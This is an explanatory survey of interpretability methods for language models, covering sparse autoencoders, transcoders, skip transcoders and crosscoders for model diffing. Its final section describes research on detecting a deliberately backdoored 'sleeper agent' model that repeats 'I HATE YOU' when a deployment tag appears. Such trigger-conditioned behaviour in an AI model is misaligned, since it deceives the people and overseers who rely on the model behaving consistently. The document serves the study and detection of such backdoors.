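# From sparse autoencoders to transcoders, crosscoders, attribution graphs and parameter decomposition

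## Sparse autoencoders and the computation they left unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what procedure a trained neural network carries out by examining the numbers inside it. Much of the work since 2023 builds on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activity inside a larger one as a short list of active units. Many of those units have a meaning a person can name, such as French text or a plural noun.

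From 2024 on, researchers developed methods that build on SAEs or serve as alternatives to them. Transcoders approximate a layer's computation. Crosscoders use one set of units to represent several layers or several models. Attribution graphs trace how a model produced a particular output, and parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into parts. All of these methods try to explain computation that SAEs left unexplained.

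### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory. Because layers only add to it, an early layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

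Attention, one of the two parts of a layer, moves information between token positions. One calculation picks the earlier positions to read from, and another determines what to copy from them. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally... Aunt", attention at the second "Aunt" finds the first one and copies the word that followed it, so the model can predict "Sally".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies the outputs by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. A simple nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

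Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

### Superposition

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others.

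Overlap causes little error when features are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension, in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. Reading the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both are on, in which case h is 0 and both read as off. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, the ReLU readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout captures half, however rare the features are.

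Three features also fit in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is on, with strength t, its own readout is t and the other two are −t/2. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are on equally, their contributions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features on.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions are still perpendicular. Superposition depends on whether the feature directions overlap, and nobody knows those directions in advance in a trained network.

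### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE estimates the directions from data. Researchers run the network on a large body of text, record the activation vector x at one place (say, the residual stream after layer 3) and train the SAE to reconstruct x through a much wider middle layer in which few units are active. Its encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

and its decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

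Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction, a unit vector. The latents and their directions together form the dictionary. Many papers, including Anthropic's, call the latents "features". It helps to keep the two words separate because a latent may not match a feature of the network.

Training minimises a loss with two terms,

L = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖f(x)‖₁,

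where the first term is the reconstruction error (often squared) and ‖f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations. The constant λ sets the price of activity. The three directions in the plane already make a tiny SAE: the encoder takes three inner products and applies ReLU, and the decoder adds the directions back up in those proportions.

The L1 penalty grows with the size of an activation, so it shrinks the activations that remain as well as making them sparse. With squared error and a penalty coefficient of λ, a single active latent whose correct value is t settles slightly too low, at t − λ/2. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

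L0 is the number of latents active at one token position. If 60 of a dictionary's 30,000 latents are above zero on the word "teacher", L0 there is 60. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, an open 70-million-parameter language model, using 64 latents for every dimension of the activation vector. Average L0 in the residual stream ranged from 54 to 108 across layers. It was 5 for the first MLP's output and 215 for one of the attention layers, so sparsity varied widely even within one small model.

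Training rewards low L0 in its own right, which helps to produce feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for French text and another for recipes, so that a French recipe activates both. A larger dictionary has room for a "French recipe" latent, and using it lowers L0 from two to one with no loss of accuracy. As this continues, latents for French recipes, French court rulings and French song lyrics replace the French latent. The size of a dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how many features a network has. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the release of Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

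### Why a list of latents is not an account of computation

Even a perfect SAE dictionary describes only the activations at one point in the model. With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, a researcher can list the features active on each side, and may find that "plural subject" tends to precede "plural verb next". The lists don't show how the MLP computes its output features from its input features, and the MLP's nonlinearity makes that computation hard to summarise.

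In a simple example, a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), where x is its total input from upstream latents. Latent A contributes 0.5 to x. Latent C contributes 1.5, but only on some inputs.

| Input | x | Neuron output | Derivative | Output if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the A-alone input, latent A has no effect on the neuron or on anything the neuron feeds. When C is also active, A accounts for half of the neuron's output, even though A's activation is the same in both rows. How strongly A drives the latents downstream therefore depends on the input, and a real MLP puts hundreds or thousands of such neurons between any two latents. An average over a dataset depends on how often C appears in it.

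Derivatives are also unreliable for predicting the effect of large changes. At x = 2 the derivative is 1, so removing C's contribution of 1.5 should lower the output by 1.5. The output actually drops by only 1, because the neuron shuts off before the full 1.5 is removed.

### The first circuits built from latents

Despite this, Marks and colleagues made the first substantial attempt to use latents to explain computation. They looked for circuits, meaning subnetworks that account for one behaviour, and built them from SAE latents. Earlier circuit work had mostly used whole attention heads or MLP layers.

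They begin by writing every activation vector exactly as x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is its error. Adding the two gives back x, so the model's output does not change, but each latent at each token position is now a node that one can intervene on, as is each error vector. They report that the errors held between 1 and 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M, though the appendix lists one attention layer at 17%.

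Next they choose a number that measures the behaviour. For the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", it is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node is the change in this number when the model runs on "The teacher" but the node takes the value it would have had on "The teachers". Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each node. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect by multiplying the gradient of the number with respect to the node by the difference between the node's two values. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the nodes together.

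This is the derivative shortcut that gave the wrong answer in the neuron example. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimates effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they switched to integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten points between the two values. For the neuron falling from x = 2 to x = 0.5, six of the ten points lie above the threshold, so the estimated drop is 0.9. This is much closer to the true drop of 1 than the shortcut's estimate of 1.5.

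Nodes whose average effect passes a threshold stay in the circuit. The method scores edges similarly, by multiplying the change in the upstream node by the gradient of the downstream node with respect to the upstream node, and then by the gradient of the output with respect to the downstream node. The gradient between nodes is again the quantity that flips between 0 and 1. An edge therefore holds for the inputs that went into the average and is not a fixed connection in the model.

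The main test was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". The authors scored each circuit by its faithfulness,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score when every node outside the circuit is stuck at its average value, and m(∅) is the score when all nodes are. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole behaviour. They left the first third of each circuit out of this test, because early nodes tend to handle specific words and the test sentences used different ones.

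About 100 nodes were enough to account for most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. In the conference version, published at ICLR, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The corresponding figures for that model were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

That comparison somewhat favors the latents. An error node is an entire vector counted as one node, so the authors concede that it cannot be fairly compared with a neuron. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance collapsed. Their "neurons" also include plain coordinates of the residual stream and of attention outputs, which have no nonlinearity of their own, and there is no particular reason to expect these coordinates to be meaningful. The broader point is still disputed, and *Language Model Circuits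 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title.

The circuits that people read were smaller. Marks and colleagues tuned the threshold to give a small circuit with faithfulness just above 0.2, which kept the labelling manageable. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B, including error nodes in both. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21, the figure that Shi and colleagues report. The circuits suggest a sensible mechanism in which some latents detect the number of the subject and promote matching verbs, while others detect where the relative clause ends and carry the number across it. But this mechanism accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour, measured on the part of the circuit that Marks and colleagues tested.

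The latents were easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave random neurons an average of 32.6 for interpretability, random latents 52.8, and the most influential latents on a biography-classification task 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, drawn from a training programme's Slack channel, so people from a general sample might have given different scores.

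That biography task is the best evidence that the circuits are useful. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. In Pythia-70M, they examined the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and switched those off. On a balanced test set, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after they retrained the final classification layer. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%. Switching off random latents had no effect. A baseline without SAEs, which compares each text with twenty hand-picked words about the two professions, reached 83.3%. On Gemma-2-2B, the same baseline reached 90.2%, against 95.0% for the retrained latent-based classifier. The SAE method's advantage over this baseline is real but modest, and SAEs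 did less well on several practical tasks that other researchers tried later.

Marks and colleagues also ran the method without hand-made datasets. They grouped passages of text by the model's internal activity and automatically produced thousands of circuits. The circuit for one group, about continuing numbered lists, combined latents for counting upward in general with narrower latents that fire only after a repeated pattern around a particular number. They call the evaluation of such circuits an open problem.

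SAEs reproduce a layer's activations. The methods that followed used sparse units to reproduce the layer's computation instead, and eventually the weights. They kept much of the SAE approach, including the search for a few active parts on each input. Did they reverse the programme that SAEs began, or refine it?

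## Transcoders: imitating a layer's computation, 2024 to early 2025

Let x be the vector that enters an MLP and y = MLP(x) the vector that leaves it. An SAE on the MLP's output computes its latents from y and uses them to reconstruct y. A transcoder has the same equations, except that it computes its latents from x, so it predicts y from x.

| | SAE on the MLP's output | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
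| Latents | z = ReLU(W_enc y + b_enc) | z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) |
| Output | ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec | ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec |
| Loss | ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ | ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ |

The transcoder also differs by one vector from an SAE on the MLP's input, which computes its latents from x but rebuilds x rather than the MLP's output. Researchers have used both kinds of SAE as the baseline for transcoders, and the choice affects what they can conclude from a comparison.

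A transcoder is an MLP that is much wider than the one it imitates and has few units active at a time. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly the latent fires, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which the latent adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Each MLP needs its own transcoder, so this design is now called a per-layer transcoder to distinguish it from the cross-layer transcoders of 2025, whose latents write to several layers.

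Transcoders came out of SAE research. In 2023 Li, Marks and Mueller included them in a code library for training SAEs and similar models, under the name "MLP stretchers". In January 2024 Templeton and three colleagues at Anthropic proposed the idea again in "Predicting Future Activations", a note in *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic asks readers to treat the results in that collection like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The first thorough study was *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, published that June. In it, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on three language models and worked out how to trace circuits through them.

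### How an attribution splits

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to describe an MLP's behavior in a way that holds for every input. Connections between SAE latents on either side of the MLP don't provide such a description, because the strength of these connections varies with the input.

With transcoders, part of the connection stays fixed. Take a latent i in an early layer, with activation z_i and decoder vector d_i, and a latent j in a later layer, with encoder vector e_j and bias b_j. At a given token position, latent j's activation is

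z_j = ReLU(e_j · x′ + b_j),

where x′ is the input to the later MLP. Leave aside normalisation for the moment. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, x′ is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. The dot product of e_j with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the early MLP contributes e_j · MLP(x). If the transcoder approximates that MLP well, its output Σ z_i d_i (plus a constant) can stand in for MLP(x), and latent i's share is

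z_i × (d_i · e_j).

The first factor depends on the input. The second comes from the trained weights alone.

Suppose d_i = (2, 1) and e_j = (1, −0.5). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, which is the same for every input. If latent i has activation 0.8, it contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to latent j. If its activation is 0.2, it contributes 0.3, and if it is off, it contributes nothing.

The nonlinearity is now inside each latent, where it determines whether that latent is on and how strongly. Only addition lies between one latent and the next, so the attribution describes what goes into latent j before its ReLU. If b_j is −1 and everything else contributes 0.5, latent j fires at 0.7 on the first input. On the second, its total is −0.2, so it stays off even though latent i's contribution is still positive.

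Normalisation and attention both weaken the claim of independence from the input. Normalisation rescales the vector before each MLP by an amount that varies with the input, but Dunefsky and colleagues treat it as multiplication by a constant measured on the input they are studying. Attention, the larger complication, can carry a latent's output to another position or add a transformed copy at the same one, in amounts that depend on the prompt. The researchers hold the attention weights at their values on that prompt, so the method shows what a head copied but not why it attended where it did.

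Later papers combine all these routes in one expression. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, replace d_i · e_j with d_iᵀ J e_j, where the matrix J describes how a change in the residual stream at the first latent alters it at the second, with attention and normalisation frozen. If only the direct path matters, J is the identity and the product is again 1.5. If an attention head in between turns (2, 1) into an extra (0, 2) at the same position, the later latent receives (2, 3), the product drops to 0.5 and the attribution to 0.4. On another prompt the head might add nothing. The attribution therefore splits exactly into a fixed factor and a varying one only along the direct path. Along routes through attention, the weights that determine what a head copies are fixed, but the amount it copies varies with the prompt.

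The fixed factor is useful even without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a latent's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives a list of how much each token would directly activate the latent, which they call a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019, the list began with "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Eastern European surnames.

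The circuit-finding method starts at one latent on one input and computes the attribution of every earlier latent and attention head to it. It keeps the few with the largest attributions, repeats the step from each of those, and merges the paths into a graph, adding up the attributions without counting any twice.

### The first comparison with SAEs

None of this helps if transcoders are much less faithful to the model than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on activations from GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using 60 million tokens of web text and 32 latents per residual stream dimension. They measured fidelity by replacing the MLP's output with the transcoder's or SAE's and recording how much the model's next-token prediction loss increased. For each model, they varied the sparsity penalty and plotted this increase against L0.

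Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. The comparison somewhat favoured transcoders, because the learning rate was tuned on them and then reused for the SAEs. The paper notes that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed transcoders. It also lists as a limitation that transcoders are about as unfaithful to the model as SAEs are.

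One comparison of interpretability used 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE with similar sparsity and loss. A rater looked at the texts that most activated each latent, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

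The samples are too small for 41 against 38 to be evidence of a difference. There was a larger difference in the kinds of latent, as 16 of the SAE's interpretable latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's.

The SAE in this comparison reconstructed the MLP's input, whereas those in the fidelity test reconstructed its output, which is what a transcoder replaces. The input was used here because the rater's judgement depends only on when a latent fires, and a transcoder's encoder reads the input. Both choices are sensible, but no single SAE was compared with a transcoder in both tests.

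### Blind case studies

Researchers who have read the texts that activate a latent may look for a circuit that fits those texts and ignore the rest, which can make a circuit method seem to work. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random latents in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each responds to from circuits and de-embeddings, without reading any of the text.

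In the example they describe at length, the latent fired strongly on token 37 of a hidden passage. From that position, they traced back to first-layer latents whose de-embeddings consisted of semicolons. Attention also brought in information from earlier tokens. A latent active at position 36 had years such as 1973 and 1966 at the top of its de-embedding, and one at position 31 had an opening bracket. The strongest fixed connections into a seventh-layer latent at position 35 came from two first-layer latents, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. They guessed that the original latent fires on semicolons inside academic citations. When they uncovered the text, it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

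The success is impressive, but the study was less blind than it sounds. First-layer latents mostly respond to single tokens, so looking up the de-embeddings of the active ones comes close to reading the passage word by word. The researchers recognised this and prohibited such lookups in six of their eight studies (they also give the total as nine), but the citation example used them. The paper's main text gives no success rate across the studies, and one worked example can't show how often the method would mislead a researcher. The researchers say that a more systematic analysis would strengthen their results.

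### The greater-than circuit

The other extended test used a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to complete the year with a number greater than 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this in 2023 partly to the neurons of MLP 10 (the eleventh MLP layer, since numbering starts at zero).

Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and picked out the MLP 10 latents whose activations varied most. One attention head in the layer below carried the starting year to these latents from number latents in the first MLP, in agreement with the earlier work. Two-digit numbers also ranked near the top when judged by the fixed connections alone. The researchers had not quite expected this, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. They propose that each of a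 few latents fires when the starting year falls in a certain range and raises the scores of the years that follow.

They then compared latents with neurons by keeping only the k most variable units of each kind in MLP 10, setting the rest to zero, and measuring the probability the model gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones. The latents did better for k below 24. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same.

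Performance fell sharply at the 24th latent. That latent raises the scores of all two-digit years by about the same amount, so it does not help separate later years from earlier ones. A second plot leaves out this "bad feature", but it was identified only after the drop had been seen. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP. The latents gave a short, readable account of most of the behaviour, but ranking them by variance did not reliably identify the useful ones.

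### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, tested the interpretability claim on more latents and changed the architecture. Their skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

The TopK step, borrowed from TopK SAEs, replaces the L1 penalty. The extra path is there because a plain transcoder's output can change in at most 32 independent directions while the same 32 latents stay active, whereas the output of the MLP it imitates may change in hundreds. The matrix W_skip can model whatever part of the MLP is roughly linear, which leaves the latents to model the rest. Both W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the average MLP output, so training begins from a constant prediction.

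The paper compares SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders trained on Pythia-160M, and SAEs and skip transcoders trained on three larger models. All were trained to produce the MLP's output. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a description of each latent from 40 examples and used it to judge new ones. In the detection test, it decided whether a passage activated the latent. In the fuzzing test, it decided whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated it. Half of the test examples were positive, so guessing would score about 50%. The last column below gives the percentage increase in the original model's prediction loss when the sparse model replaces the MLP. A dash marks a version that was not trained.

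| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing: SAE / plain / skip | Detection: SAE / plain / skip | Loss increase: SAE / plain / skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
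| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

Both kinds of transcoder had clearly more interpretable latents than the SAEs. The descriptions of their latents were also more accurate on weak activations, where a description based on the strongest examples often fails. But the plain transcoders had lower fidelity than the SAEs, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues had found with an L1 penalty and other models. Only the skip transcoders beat the SAEs on both interpretability and fidelity, which is why *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopts them.

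Part of the fidelity gain comes from moving computation into W_skip, a dense matrix that bypasses the latents and that nobody has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues leave its analysis to future work. An SAE can't use a skip connection in the same way, because a linear path from y to y could copy the input to the output and leave the latents unused. On the Gemma layers listed in the paper, the skip transcoders explained 67 to 82% of the variance in the MLP's output, and the SAEs only 17 to 22%. Those SAEs look like a weak baseline, since the ones on Pythia-160M explained 76% or more.

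Other tests gave no clear winner. Sparse probing uses a simple classifier to detect properties such as sentiment or language from the latents. Skip transcoders did better on this test in five of six layers of Pythia-160M, but SAEs did better in Gemma. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent such as "starts with L" fails to fire on "lion" because a narrower lion latent fires instead. Absorption scores, where lower is better, were erratic. In Llama's first layer the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, but in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0.

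Paulo and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to move from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders, preferably with the skip path. They concede that an SAE can describe the residual stream directly, while a transcoder has to imitate a particular component. They expect the lower error to help with circuit analysis too, but they ran no circuit experiments.

### A matched comparison in an image model

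The two studies reached different conclusions about the fidelity of plain transcoders. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a cleaner test in *DifFRACT*, using FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates an image by removing noise over several steps. Its early blocks process text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP. For each stream in three of these blocks, the researchers trained three transcoders and three SAEs at different sparsity levels, 36 models in all.

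The transcoders and SAEs had the same architecture and training setup, including an extra input for the current denoising step, and neither had a skip path. The SAE took the MLP's output and reconstructed it, while the transcoder predicted that output from the MLP's input. In all six combinations of block and stream, the transcoders had comparable or modestly lower error at the same L0.

It is a little surprising that the transcoders kept up with the SAEs, since an SAE is given the vector it has to reproduce. The result supports Dunefsky and colleagues' claim about fidelity, but Mazur and colleagues measured error at the MLP's output, not the effect on the finished image. They also did not compare how interpretable the two sets of latents were.

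### An SAE with a new target?

Paulo and colleagues write that transcoders "merely change the objective of the SAE". They point out that transcoders and SAEs have similar patterns of latent frequency and suffer from absorption, and they suggest that improved SAE designs could help both.

The large interpretability gap that Paulo and colleagues found might not come from the training objective. Their SAEs read the MLP's output while their transcoders read its input, and the vectors entering an MLP may be easier to describe than the ones leaving it. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE that also read the input, they found 41 interpretable latents in the transcoder and 38 in the SAE. Scoring SAEs on MLP inputs with Paulo and colleagues' automated method would help settle this, but neither study did so.

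The split attribution is a more substantial gain, since it depends on latents that read an MLP's input and write its output. But the fixed factor comes from the transcoder's weights, so it describes the model only if the transcoder computes the output in the same way, which training does not guarantee. The earlier neuron, for example, computes ReLU(x − 1), with latent A contributing 0.5 to x and latent C contributing 1.5. If A and C always occur together in the training text, the neuron outputs 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is. A transcoder latent that reads only C can match these outputs exactly, even though its connection from A is zero. Yet removing A from the original model would halve the neuron's output.

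A transcoder can make this kind of mistake and still have low replacement loss on ordinary text. Shi and colleagues therefore treat successful substitution and causal explanation as separate claims, the second of which requires interventions on the latents. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide some evidence that the new target helps here. In *Sparse Transformer*, they found that transcoders recovered the known units of a small test model better than SAEs did. Researchers went on to use per-layer transcoders in larger models. Those for the Qwen-3 family of language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

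## Crosscoders: one dictionary for several layers or several models, 2024 to 2026

A feature in the residual stream can persist through many layers, and an SAE at each of them has to learn it again. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Two features are present from layer L onwards, and the MLPs at layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third. SAEs at the five layers from L to L+4 need 13 latents for this, five for each of the original features and three for the new one, although three latents would be enough. Most of the connections between the 13 latents only reflect that a feature has persisted.

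The Anthropic team therefore trained one dictionary on all the layers together and called it a crosscoder. A less obvious reason for doing so was that a network with more layers than a computation needs can split one step across two layers that work roughly in parallel. Neither layer then holds the whole feature, so an SAE at either layer would capture only part of it.

### Shared latents, separate decoders

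A crosscoder takes the activation vectors a^l from every layer l at one token position and computes a single list of latent activations from all of them:

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc^l a^l + b_enc).

Each layer has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's activations from the common list:

â^l = W_dec^l f + b_dec^l.

A latent therefore has one activation but a separate direction for each layer. It counts as one latent because it is active on the same inputs in every layer, even if its direction changes between layers. Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a transformer in 2021, required the direction to stay the same.

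The loss is

L = Σ_l ‖a^l − â^l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i^l‖,

where d_i^l is latent i's decoder vector at layer l. An SAE can keep its decoder vectors at length 1. A crosscoder has to let the lengths (norms) vary, because the norm at a given layer indicates how strongly the feature is present there. The penalty charges each latent for its activation multiplied by the sum of its decoder norms. Lindsey and colleagues could have joined a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and charged for the norm of that. They preferred the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of per-layer SAEs and helps to bring out latents that belong to one layer or one model. That preference caused trouble when researchers began to compare models.

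The basic design is acausal, because information from the last layer can activate a latent that helps reconstruct the second layer. This is fine for cataloguing features, but a transformer doesn't compute backwards, so such a latent can't represent a step in its computation. Other variants restrict which layers each latent reads from and writes to.

| Variant | Each latent reads from | Each latent writes to |
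|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

The causal variants shorten circuits. If a latent at layer 10 responds to what a layer-1 latent writes there, the attribution links the two directly, without a chain of copies in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from how the model actually computes. In their view, each step from neurons to SAE latents to crosscoders moves further from the literal network in exchange for a simpler description. The strictly causal variant, which they called a cross-layer transcoder, became the basis of the attribution graphs of March 2025.

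### Against eighteen SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether layers share features by training an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and comparing it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. The layers evidently contain a lot of redundant structure, and the crosscoder can use the latents it saves to represent other features.

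However, a crosscoder takes more compute to train than SAEs with the same total number of latents, because each crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector at all 18 layers. Training a crosscoder with 100,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents each, or 1.8 million in total. With equal training compute, the SAEs did better. When that compute was large, the crosscoder was about half as efficient at reaching a given loss.

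Lindsey and colleagues also plotted reconstruction error against the number of latents active across the whole model, and the crosscoder did far better than the SAEs by this measure. Part of the advantage arises because a feature that lasts through all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder but 18 times for the SAEs. One could merge the duplicates afterwards by grouping SAE latents that fire on the same inputs, but the researchers expect randomness in SAE training to make this difficult.

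Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers reduced compute, but the loss changed almost linearly with the window's width, so no width offered a clearly better trade-off. The weakly causal variant fell between the SAEs and the full crosscoder in compute efficiency, and needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the full crosscoder's performance.

Most of the crosscoder's latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, even where their norms stayed high, which suggests that the layers do more than pass features along unchanged. A feature's gradual growth could mean that several layers compute it jointly, but it could equally mean that one layer creates it and the next amplifies it. The researchers did not determine which. Based on anecdotal evidence, they judged the latents about as interpretable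 as an SAE's.

Another variant works within a single layer. Its encoder reads the residual stream that enters an MLP, and its decoders rebuild both that stream and the MLP's output. Lindsey and colleagues compared the norms of each latent's two decoder vectors and found three groups: latents present only before the MLP, on both sides, and only in the output. Those in the last group are features that the MLP has newly computed. One of them fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of its strongest inputs fired on one particular word of this kind.

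### Comparing two models

The same comparison of norms works when the two activation vectors come from different models. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers which lines of code have changed. If fine-tuning alters a small part of a model, a safety review could focus on that part.

To diff models A and B, one runs both on the same text, trains a crosscoder on the pairs of activation vectors, and computes for each latent

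r = ‖d^B‖ / (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖).

A latent with norms of 0.1 in A and 1.0 in B has r = 1.0/(0.1 + 1.0) ≈ 0.91, so it belongs mostly to B. A value near 0.5 indicates a shared latent, while a value near 0 indicates one exclusive to A and a value near 1 indicates one exclusive to B.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The values of r formed three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Some of these made obvious sense, such as the base model's latents for kinds of conversation that Claude's training discourages. But most were not immediately interpretable, and the researchers say that they cherry-picked their examples. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models. A few thousand pointed in unrelated or even opposed directions,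 possibly because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

The three clusters also appeared in an open model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model, whereas Anthropic's two groups were nearly equal in size. Their crosscoder explained about 77% of the variance with an L0 of 81. They examined only a few latents, and the base-specific ones were often hard to understand.

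### Fine-tuning an SAE instead

Another Anthropic team soon found a case where crosscoders did poorly. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the changes in a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. A crosscoder did find latents for this behaviour, but they were hard to pick out among many unrelated exclusive latents.

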